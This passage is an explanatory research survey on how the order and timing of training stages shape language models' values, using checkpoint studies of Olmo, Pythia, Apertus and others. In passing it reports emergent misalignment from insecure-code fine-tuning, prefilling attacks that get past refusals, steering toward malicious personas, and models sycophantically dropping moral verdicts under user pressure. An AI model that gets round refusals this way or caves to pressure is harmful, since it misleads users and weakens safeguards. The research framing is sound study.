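# Measuring how the order and timing of training stages shape a language model's values: checkpoint tracking and stage-reordering experiments

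## Training stages, checkpoints and what counts as a schedule effect

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Developers train the model in stages, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. During training the model acquires tendencies, such as whether it flatters users or corrects them, and whether it ranks privacy above security. These tendencies clearly come in part from what the model was trained on. It is harder to tell how much they come from the training schedule, which is the order, timing, length and mixing of the stages and their data.

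### The usual pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its whole training sequence with numbers, and its Olmo 3 family follows a fairly typical arrangement. The table gives the amounts that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports for the reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The percentages are shares of the 6.13 trillion tokens in the first four rows.

| Stage | Material | Objective | Amount |
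|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | Predict the next token | 5.93 trillion tokens (96.8%) |
| Midtraining | High-quality text, maths and code problems, some instructions | Predict the next token | 100 billion tokens (1.6%) |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | Predict the next token | 50 billion tokens (0.8%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses with written-out reasoning | Predict the tokens of the example response | 45.4 billion tokens (0.7%) |
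| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of responses, one better than the other | Favour the chosen response over the rejected one | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with a way to score answers | Make high-scoring answers more likely | 104,869 prompts |

Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and uses nearly all of the training tokens. Midtraining keeps the same training objective but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) associates midtraining with a shift to higher-quality data and a falling learning rate (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). These two stages produce the base model, which continues a text but does not yet act as an assistant.

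Everything after that is post-training. SFT trains the model to imitate example responses. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Its loss compares both probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, which penalises moving far from that copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Olmo 3 uses groups of eight, so its reinforcement learning run of 1,400 updates with 64 prompts each covers about 717,000 answers. If every answer reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens, the total would be less than 24 billion tokens.

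The order in the table is common but not fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes running reinforcement learning before SFT. The team pretrains its 375-billion-parameter flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens and midtrains it on about 1.9 trillion. It then uses reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists from the same base, merges their weights into one model, and runs SFT on 330 billion tokens. For the smallest model in the family, the team alternates between mathematics and coding, twice each, because reinforcement learning on mathematics from a late midtraining checkpoint had made the model's outputs too uniform.

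Developers differ in how they name training stages as well as how they order them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) classes midtraining, which used roughly 60 billion tokens of instruction data, as part of post-training. Another developer might call that data SFT. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and they describe training as a sequence of phases, each consisting of a dataset and an objective. That notation is useful for comparing two developers' "midtraining" results when they seem to disagree.

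### Checkpoints, dispositions and expressed values

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so they can resume a crashed run, but each is also a working model that anyone can query. Some open projects release many of them. K2-Horizon comes with 380 across six models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced the release of thousands.

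Researchers usually measure either dispositions or expressed values in a checkpoint. A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model does or chooses, measured from its behaviour, such as how often it gives way over several hundred prompts when a user insists on a false claim. An expressed value is narrower. It is what the model's answers favour when a question forces a choice between goods or positions, such as whether a city should keep street cameras that reduce theft and record everybody. A model can express a value on a questionnaire and then act against it in a task, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other. Both terms describe regularities in output and imply nothing about inner experience or conviction.

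### The contrast that defines a schedule effect

Let D be a fixed collection of training data, let s and s′ be two schedules for it, and let Y(D, s) be some outcome in the final model, say the percentage of prompts on which it gives way to the false claim. The schedule effect is

Y(D, s) − Y(D, s′).

If the model gives in on 30% of prompts after s and on 22% after s′, the effect is 8 percentage points. Both models were trained on the same content, so content cannot explain the difference.

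Holding D fixed takes more care than it seems to, because moving material to another stage can also change the training objective. If an essay on honesty is in the pretraining corpus, the model learns to predict every word of it. If the same essay is recast as an assistant's answer and used in SFT, the model learns to produce it in reply to a question. A clean comparison either keeps the objective constant while the material moves or swaps whole stages, with both their data and their objectives.

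Chance also affects where a run ends, so two runs with identical schedules produce somewhat different models if they use different seeds, the random numbers that set the initial weights or the shuffling of the data. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) therefore defines the effect of data order as an average over seeds, comparing pairs of runs that share a seed but differ in order. It suggests, as a practical default, at least five seeds for small experiments and three for costly ones. It also describes a design called branch-and-hold, in which the experimenter stops a run, copies its complete state, continues the two copies on the same batches of data in different orders, and then trains both to the end. The complete state includes the weights and other values, such as the running averages of past gradients that modern optimizers keep. If a developer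 resets these averages at a stage boundary in one run but not the other, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of order.

Order, timing, dose and mixing are easy to confuse. Order is which material comes first. Timing is when some material enters training, for instance a tenth or nine tenths of the way through a run. Dose is how much of that material there is, and mixing is its share of the data during the window in which it appears. Changing the dose changes D, so the result is not a schedule effect. The other three are properties of the schedule, but experimenters cannot vary them fully independently, because dose equals the share multiplied by the length of the window. If the dose is fixed at a billion tokens, a 10% share needs a window of 10 billion tokens and a 50% share needs 2 billion, so changing the share moves the start or end of the window.

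Liu and colleagues trained small models, of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens and compared two ways of adding computer code. In one arm, code made up 20% of the data from 12.6 billion tokens onward, and in the other it made up all of the data from 83 billion tokens onward. The first arm did better, both on code and in retaining general text. But by those figures it also had about 23 billion tokens of code against 45 billion, and it introduced code much earlier, so the comparison does not show that mixing alone caused the result. When they varied start time and share separately, the two interacted. A high share of code was acceptable with an early start, but a late start required a low share. The effect of timing may therefore depend on the mixture.

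Testing the checkpoints of a single run shows when a disposition appears. Suppose a model declines 5% of dangerous requests before SFT and 60% after it. SFT caused the rise in that model, since nothing else changed the weights in between. But the checkpoints don't show whether the same examples would have produced the same refusals in midtraining, or whether the final figure would differ had DPO come first. The only direct way to find out is to repeat the training with that change and compare the two runs, which gives an estimate of the effect of order or timing.

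### Why order matters at all

The order of training stages can matter because each small correction to the model depends on the model's current state. If the corrections were fixed in advance, they would add up to the same total in any order, like a column of numbers.

Take a model with a single weight x, starting at 0. Stage A has the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and stage B has the loss (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1. Each stage takes one step, which halves the distance between x and that stage's minimum.

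- A then B: stage A leaves x at 0, where it already is, and stage B moves it halfway to 1. It ends at 0.5.
- B then A: stage B moves x to 0.5, and stage A halves that. It ends at 0.25.

Both orders use the same data, number of steps and starting point, and the schedule effect is 0.25. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the general rule for one small step on each source. With step size η, the difference between the two final sets of weights is approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where g is the gradient of a stage's loss at the starting point (its slope) and H is the second derivative (how fast the slope changes). In the example, η is 1/2, both second derivatives are 1, g_A is 0 and g_B is −1, so the formula gives 1/4 × (0 + 1) = 0.25, which is exact in this case. If neither loss had any curvature, the difference would be zero, because the two updates would simply add up in either order.

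The same thing happens in real language models. Sweeney trained four of them on pairs of sources, such as legal and biomedical text, with one step on each source. In 92% of cases, Sweeney could tell from the difference in weights which model had followed which order, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the trace faded with further training. The formula is also strictly local, and the experiment's few small steps are far fewer than those in a pipeline of trillions of tokens. The formula doesn't describe the optimizers that developers mostly use, either. Sweeney reports from a companion paper that with AdamW, which carries those running averages, the effect of reordering grows in proportion to η instead of η², which makes it larger for small steps.

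If each stage of the toy example runs for ten halvings, A then B ends at about 0.999, and B then A at about 0.001. Order still matters a great deal, but only because the last stage erases almost all of the first stage's effect, which is a recency effect. Early training can leave a lasting mark only if something stops the later stage from erasing it.

The later stage may be too short to erase the earlier one's effect. When each stage halved the distance to its target, B then A ended at 0.25 instead of 0, and the remaining 0.25 came from B. Post-training is short compared with pretraining, and DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, so some of this incompleteness is by design. A falling learning rate also leaves part of the earlier stage's effect in place, and it can reverse which order gives the higher value. If the first stage still closes half the distance but the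 second closes only a tenth, A then B, which previously ended higher, now ends at 0.1, while B then A ends at 0.45, although the data have not changed.

The remaining possibility is a landscape with more than one valley. Both toy losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that training reaches from anywhere. The losses of neural networks are not. Imagine a final stage whose loss has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and at +1, with a ridge at 0. If early training leaves the weight at −0.1 it rolls into the left valley, and from +0.1 into the right one, and no amount of further training in small steps brings it across. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) puts the general point this way: under convexity order is irrelevant to the final solution, while in neural networks it affects which basin the training converges to. (The first half presupposes that all the data keep coming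 round until training converges on their common minimum. In the example above A and B each came once, which is why order mattered there even with two bowls.)

### Lasting marks or overwriting

Two expectations follow, and experiments on language models can test them against each other. The first is that early training leaves tendencies that later stages hide but do not remove. The second is that later stages overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a developer who cares about a model's values only needs to get the final stages right.

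The first expectation comes largely from work on vision. In animals, a critical period is a window in early life during which a sensory deficit does permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered in its first weeks, for example, never recovers normal sight in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in networks that classify small photographs. They trained the networks first on blurred images, then on sharp ones for 160 more epochs (passes through the data). Unless they removed the blur within the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was higher, by up to a factor of three, however long training continued. In a second experiment they kept the blurred stretch at 40 epochs and changed only when it started, which tested timing separately from duration. The harm was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30,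 and a late blur did little or nothing. The pattern also held at a constant learning rate, so a falling rate cannot be the whole explanation. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later found such periods in much simpler models, where they depended on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

This result may not carry over to values. In the same networks, only the loss of fine visual detail did lasting damage; turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels did not. If a model's dispositions are more like labels than like edges and textures, the vision results favour the second expectation.

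Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on two languages, either interleaved from the start or one after the other, with the same data and the same number of passes. Models trained on the second language later learned it at least as well as those trained on both from the start, but they forgot the first. Something like a human critical period appeared only when the researchers added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered for the first language.

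Forgetting may be less complete than it looks, though. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% measured on shuffled audio, so by that measure the German was gone. Yet models that had lost a language relearned it 14% faster than models that had never learned it, and much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language. This is a latent effect, a difference between models that shows only after further training, so a test of the finished model's behaviour would not have detected it.

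## Tracking dispositions across pretraining checkpoints

To look for lasting traces of early training in a language model's dispositions, researchers need checkpoints saved partway through pretraining and a way to test checkpoints that cannot yet follow instructions.

### The open suites

Four open model families provide copies from throughout training.

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining checkpoints | Later stages available |
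|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model | None |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 3.9 trillion (7B) | Thousands across the family, plus a dense early series for the 1B | Midtraining, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 trillion (7B) | Hundreds | Midtraining, long context, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
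| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | A little over 40 | Long context, SFT, final model |

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built for studies of this kind. The group trained each model size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. They saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, until step 143,000. All sizes saw the data in the same order, and a released tool reconstructs the exact batch at every step, so a researcher can look up what data a model had just been trained on when its behaviour changed. Biderman and colleagues used this to show that a passage's place in the training order does not affect whether the model memorises it. They also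 retrained the end of some runs with altered pronouns. For the 1-billion-parameter model, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* include the optimizer states at all 154 points. These are running averages of past gradients, and a researcher needs them to resume a run exactly.

Pythia has known defects. Its developers trained it in 16-bit arithmetic, which causes a precision problem, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran every checkpoint at 32 bits. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. Pythia's training data is also small by current standards, at 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

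The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases OLMo 2 with data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the releases for each model size, which are the base model and the SFT, DPO and final versions that follow it. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Ai2 also reran the start of training from the same initial weights and released the result as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. This series covers 37,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Over that range, it overlaps with the original release only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Large training runs are not deterministic, so the rerun differs from the original, and anyone who joins the two series into one curve should first compare them at the shared steps.

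For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released all intermediate checkpoints, the data the model trained on, and the larger pools they drew it from. The pools contain 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for long-context extension. They also released smaller samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for groups with less compute. The optimizer states are available too, since Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) loaded them for the experiments in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*.

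Apertus, a multilingual family from a Swiss public consortium, has the most parameters and training data of the four, and its data are also open. Its checkpoints are much sparser. In a blog version of their study, Wen and colleagues count just over 40 for Apertus, or roughly one per 350 billion tokens, compared with hundreds for Olmo 3.

### Questioning a model that cannot follow instructions

A base model only continues text, so an early checkpoint asked whether a city should keep its street cameras may well produce a second question or a news story about traffic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of flattery, discarded outputs in which the model made up its own question, which base models did especially often. This is reasonable, but it leaves only the prompts that a checkpoint could answer. That set grows during training, so the measured disposition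 can change because different prompts are included, even if the model's answer to each prompt stays the same.

**Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers** requires no free writing from the model. The experimenter writes a text that stops just before the answer, such as "Asked whether to keep or remove the cameras, the council should choose to", runs the checkpoint on it once, and records the probability of each answer as the next word. The score is the log-odds, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If "keep" gets 3% and "remove" gets 1%, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1, which is equivalent to a 75% probability of "keep" if all other words are ignored.

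The method produces a score for any checkpoint, because every language model gives every word some probability, but the score can mislead when the model isn't answering the question. In the example, 96% of the probability went to words that do not answer the question, yet the 75% looks like a firm opinion. The score may reflect only that "keep" is a more common word than "remove". As the model learns word frequencies, then grammar, then what a council is, the score will shift each time, and each shift can look like a change in values. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, guard against this by asking every checkpoint questions with known answers and flagging the checkpoints that fail. When answers are several words long, their log-probabilities add up word by word, so a longer option scores lower just because it is longer, and the experimenter has to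 match the lengths or correct for them.

**Varying the order and the wording** removes some of the remaining artefacts. Suppose the prompt now reads "remove or keep", and the same checkpoint gives each word a probability of 2%. The log-odds are then 0, compared with 1.1 in the original order. If being named first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds, the preference for "keep" is the average of the two orders, 0.55, which gives a corrected score of 63%. The position effect is also 0.55. If that effect faded during training, an experimenter who used only the first order would see the score fall from 75% to 63% and might conclude that the model had come to care more about privacy. Huang and Cai average over both answer orders and express each opinion once as an affirmation and once as a negation, which helps to distinguish a model that follows an opinion from one that repeats the last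 relevant word.

**Few-shot examples**, a handful of answered questions placed before the real one, show a base model the format. But if the examples all favour privacy, or the first option is always correct, the checkpoint may simply continue the pattern. The tendency to copy patterns from the prompt changes during pretraining, as the next set of experiments shows, so the curve may track copying rather than the model's dispositions. Drawing several balanced sets of examples helps, and Wen and colleagues redraw theirs with four random seeds.

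**A persona prompt** gives the model a character to continue. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) could not use the instructions that make a chat model act maliciously, so they described a man named Alex who intends harm and then began a situation in which he has found his neighbour's lost wallet. The checkpoint continues the text, and another model scores the continuation from 0 to 100 for malice and, separately, for coherence. This tests whether the checkpoint can portray a malicious man. A model that writes better will portray him better, whatever its own default tendency, so a rising score is mostly evidence of ability. The form of the prompt also makes a large difference. On the final base model, 72% of the texts from character descriptions were good enough to use, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues.

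**Giving every checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning** turns them into simple assistants that the experimenter can test with ordinary questions. Of these methods, this one is closest to how people use models. But the result describes the model after fine-tuning, and the same examples may affect two checkpoints differently. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this problem, using six checkpoints from each of three base models. If refusals become rarer from one fine-tuned checkpoint to the next, the later checkpoints may have been less inclined to refuse before fine-tuning, or they may have learned less from it.

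Whichever method researchers choose, they have to use it at every checkpoint. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3's base model complete the opening of a first-person description, but instructed the later versions to write a story. Both the model and the prompt therefore change between the first two points on their curve.

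### Abrupt swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Wen and colleagues ran the closest study so far of how behaviour changes during pretraining. They tested Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion, using six low-compute tasks in which following a surface pattern leads to the wrong answer.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Surface answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
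| Flipped answer | Reviews or questions with their usual labels swapped | The usual label | The swapped label |
| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems that all come to 83, then one that does not | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Sums that come to 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | Plainly true and false claims, then a surprising one, e.g. that a day on Mercury outlasts its year | False | True |
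| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball | The ball costs $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop persona | Around 100 innocuous facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions about him or her | None fixed in advance | The person's name, doctor and so on |

The checkpoints all come from general pretraining, where the data are in random order, so a change of stage or data mixture can't explain differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The models were not undertrained, because they were trained on 9 to 90 times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of data, the amount that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

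Scores swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints instead of rising steadily. On the version of the successive-answer test where each answer is one higher than the last, Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. On the persona test, the same model could name Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, yet its accuracy on further questions about him moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Larger models gave the right answer more often. Smaller ones sometimes looked stable only because they always failed. Olmo 3 7B, for example, stayed near 0% on letter counting throughout pretraining. Apertus showed the same kind of swings.

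Three further tests used fine-tuning. In two of them, the researchers trained checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, or on distances from an unnamed city, and then asked what the function or city was. The third, which is more relevant to values, tested for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. The researchers trained each checkpoint on code with security holes and then asked it multiple-choice questions about everyday problems, such as an annoying husband. The effect changed sign repeatedly over pretraining, with the insecure code making some checkpoints more likely to choose a harmful answer and others slightly less likely.

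Wen and colleagues tested several more ordinary explanations:

- If the evaluation were simply noisy, scores on standard tests would swing too. On ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, maths and general knowledge, they were stable.
- A small change in probability can flip an answer from right to wrong and so exaggerate a jump. The swings remained when the researchers plotted the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
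- Poor instruction-following could spoil free-form answers, but on every prompting test except the persona one the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers.
- The weights might be bouncing around from step to step. Starting from saved optimizer states, the researchers took one more training step, with learning rates as high as 0.01, and the probabilities hardly moved. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

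The first three checks are convincing. The single-step check is narrower, because the checkpoints around the collapse were 20 billion tokens of training apart. It rules out a model that fluctuates at every step, but it does not show how the change builds up over thousands of steps.

Their own explanation is that general solutions and shallow ones compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may decide which wins. They tried it out on a small scale by continuing to train one 32B checkpoint on three selections of pretraining data. Random data gave the usual swings. Data from stretches that had favoured the surface pattern held the model to the pattern, and data from stretches that had favoured the right answer held it to that. This is evidence that content can steer the swings. It is not a schedule effect, since the three arms saw different text, although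 if the explanation is right, the same batches in another order should produce swings at other times. Nobody has rerun a 32-billion-parameter model to see. (For small models, *PolyPythias* (2025) offers fifty pretraining runs with which to study variation between seeds.)

The swings can also affect what post-training achieves. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, because the first did consistently well on their tests and the second consistently badly. After both received the same SFT on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. In a separate experiment, they gave both checkpoints a general SFT on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's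 reply ("Sure, here is how") so that it can't begin with a refusal. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%.

The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also outperformed the final pretraining and midtraining checkpoints and others sampled nearby. More training improved performance on material similar to the fine-tuning data, but not transfer to other subjects or resistance to attack. The base checkpoints therefore differed in a way that standard benchmarks did not detect, and this difference affected safety behaviour after identical post-training. However, the researchers chose the pair for its contrast, and the later model was trained on 400 billion more tokens, so the 32-point gap cannot be used to estimate the difference between a typical pair.

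A tracking study can miss changes in a model's dispositions if it tests too few checkpoints or spaces them poorly. Someone who tested Olmo 3 32B only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would report a flat line at 81%. If a model fails a test at one checkpoint in ten, scattered at random, then testing five checkpoints would miss every failure 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and testing twenty would still miss them all 12% of the time. Spacing matters as much as number. Studies of early learning often double the step count from one checkpoint to the next, which works well for finding when an ability first appears but poorly for finding whether it stays. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* used this spacing with Pythia. Of its 20 checkpoints, 11 lie within the first 512 steps, and none lies between steps 64,000 and 128,000, which is 45% of the run.

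Testing several neighbouring checkpoints at each of a few points in training is better than comparing only the last pretraining checkpoint with the first midtraining one, because the spread within each group shows how much the score varies without a change of stage. A trend or a jump at a stage boundary means little unless it exceeds that spread.

The swings are also specific to the test. Checkpoints that did badly on one set of flipped film reviews tended to do badly on paraphrases of the same reviews, but the correlation with a second set of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation with topic labels was close to zero. Rewording a questionnaire therefore shows whether a result holds under new phrasing, but gives little evidence of whether the checkpoint would behave the same way on different material.

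### Persona directions and moral judgement

Most of those tests concern reasoning, as is typical. Few checkpoint studies measure values during pretraining, and many measure abilities. *How2Everything* (2026), for example, tested how well OLMo 2 7B writes usable how-to instructions, and found that its score rose from 0.09 at step 9,000 to 10.43 at the end of pretraining and 22.29 after midtraining. Huang and Cai list seven earlier studies that follow sycophancy or related biases through training, but mark only two as using intermediate pretraining checkpoints. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studies social bias but starts from the finished base model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counts left- and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's training data, but the model's answers at a given checkpoint need not match those counts.

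Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closer, though they mainly study the model's internals. They tracked four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue texts about a malicious Alex and a kind Alex, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They subtracted the average for the kind texts from the average for the malicious ones to get a direction in activation space, called a persona vector. They then added this vector to the activations while the model wrote about neutral situations. If the writing became more malicious, the vector had some influence on the trait.

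Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may exist even earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. Evil reached its full strength at around 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0. They still steered the fully post-trained model. In Apertus 8B, vectors were present at the earliest checkpoint available, 1.4% of the way through training, but the early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

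Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. Their evidence supports the claim that later training does not erase these directions, which is some evidence that early training has lasting effects. It is much weaker evidence about dispositions. Without steering, the finished base model averaged only 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and adding a vector taken from character descriptions raised this by about 13 points. Any model trained on novels must represent malice, but it may hardly ever express it by default. The vectors don't show which of its many possible characters a model will end up expressing. Seventeen checkpoints, most of them early, would also miss short swings like those Wen and colleagues found.

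Moral distinctions appear early as well. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of OLMo 2 1B's closely spaced early checkpoints to tell morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"). Accuracy was about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 33,000 or so steps. Much of this could come from recognising words like "betrayed", so Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs in which mild words make the moral difference, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson puts the onset of this harder distinction at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the simpler pairs. Both results show that a model encodes a distinction, but not which side it would take.

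Huang and Cai do measure what models choose, and on a much larger scale, with 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. They test how readily a model gives up a moral verdict. Each trial begins with a short first-person account, such as one from someone who put peanuts in the cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so that every checkpoint starts from the same place. The user then disagrees, or just mentions looking at the question again, and the researchers measure the probabilities the model gives the two verdicts at the next turn.

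At the end of main pretraining, Olmo 3 7B's average probability of abandoning its verdict was 0.46 after the neutral remark alone. Without that control, much of this instability would have looked like deference to the user. Huang and Cai count only the extra probability of switching when the user states the opposite opinion. This measure rose from 0.24 at the end of main pretraining to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions entered the mix. Scores on a single-turn version of the test, with no earlier verdict to abandon, stayed near their previous level, so the model had not simply become better at noticing opinions. The timing suggests that the new data caused the rise, but midtraining also changes the rest of the mixture and the learning rate, and one run cannot separate these effects.

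Other families developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at its first measured checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints. Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, on the checkpoints that passed the comprehension screen. An anonymous 2026 study that Huang and Cai summarise tracked a simpler habit, adopting an answer suggested in the prompt, across 25 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. It found that the habit began within a few billion tokens. Models do not all become sycophantic at the same point in training, and an obvious possible reason is that developers differ in what data they use and when they use it.

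A model may also give way to pressure equally often at two checkpoints but on largely different questions, which an average would not show. For each of their 240 moral accounts, Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure shifted the model's verdict. They then tested how well the pattern at one checkpoint predicted the pattern at the next, beyond what the answers without pressure predicted. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no help, the median between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints was between 0.01 and 0.13 in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families. K2-Horizon was the exception, with medians of 0.60 and 0.43 for two model sizes during midtraining, but even its settled pattern predicted little about which questions the released model would give way on.

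## Tracking values across post-training stages

Once SFT has taught a model to answer questions, researchers can drop most of the workarounds that base models need. They ask a checkpoint from each post-training stage the same questions and see where the answers change. Two detailed studies of this kind reached different conclusions about DPO. One concluded that SFT sets a model's values and that later preference training mostly leaves them in place, while the other found that DPO reversed some of SFT's changes.

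### Stances on 550 questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a model's value on a topic as the mix of positions it takes when people ask about it. They started from 8,100 prompts written by annotators in 75 countries, sorted them by subject, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, the death penalty and climate action. Each question had to call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate.

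Each checkpoint answers each question five times. A judge model, GPT-4o, gives the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging these over answers and questions gives three numbers per topic, which add up to 1. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

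Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability over a stage, v(t′) − v(t), where t is the start of the stage and t′ is the end. The three stance probabilities for a topic sum to one, so their drift magnitudes sum to zero. Drift time measures how early the change came. It is the number of steps before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point in the stage, divided by the total number of steps.

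The clearest case is Llama-3-3B, on which Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT using WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. The model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the steps, a drift time of 0.09. The run took roughly 6,000 steps and they saved a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 is about the shortest drift time they could have detected, and the real change may have been faster. Some of the measured rise may also be an artefact, since the first measurement comes from a base model that could not yet answer questions reliably.

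### What the SFT data pass on

Bhatia and colleagues used SFT to train four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that another language model wrote. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3-3B's neutral share on immigration changed by only 0.01, while its supportive share rose by 0.15. Each dataset leans the same way as the models trained on it. Among examples that touch on the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's are neutral and 67% of Alpaca's are supportive. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold political positions.

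Both arms use the same starting model, method and number of passes through the data, so this comparison is good evidence that the choice of SFT data shapes a model's stances. The data's content may not be the only reason, because WildChat is also more than five times as large as the other dataset.

The judge counts an answer that avoids the question as neutral, so a neutral score doesn't always reflect a balanced political position. When the researchers sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced answers. Much of the 0.38 for neutrality could therefore reflect a habit of refusing that came from GPT-3.5 through WildChat. More generally, SFT data written by another model can pass on the effects of that model's preference training, so a finding that SFT sets a model's values doesn't mean that preference training had no part in them.

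### Preference optimization with ordinary and contrasting pairs

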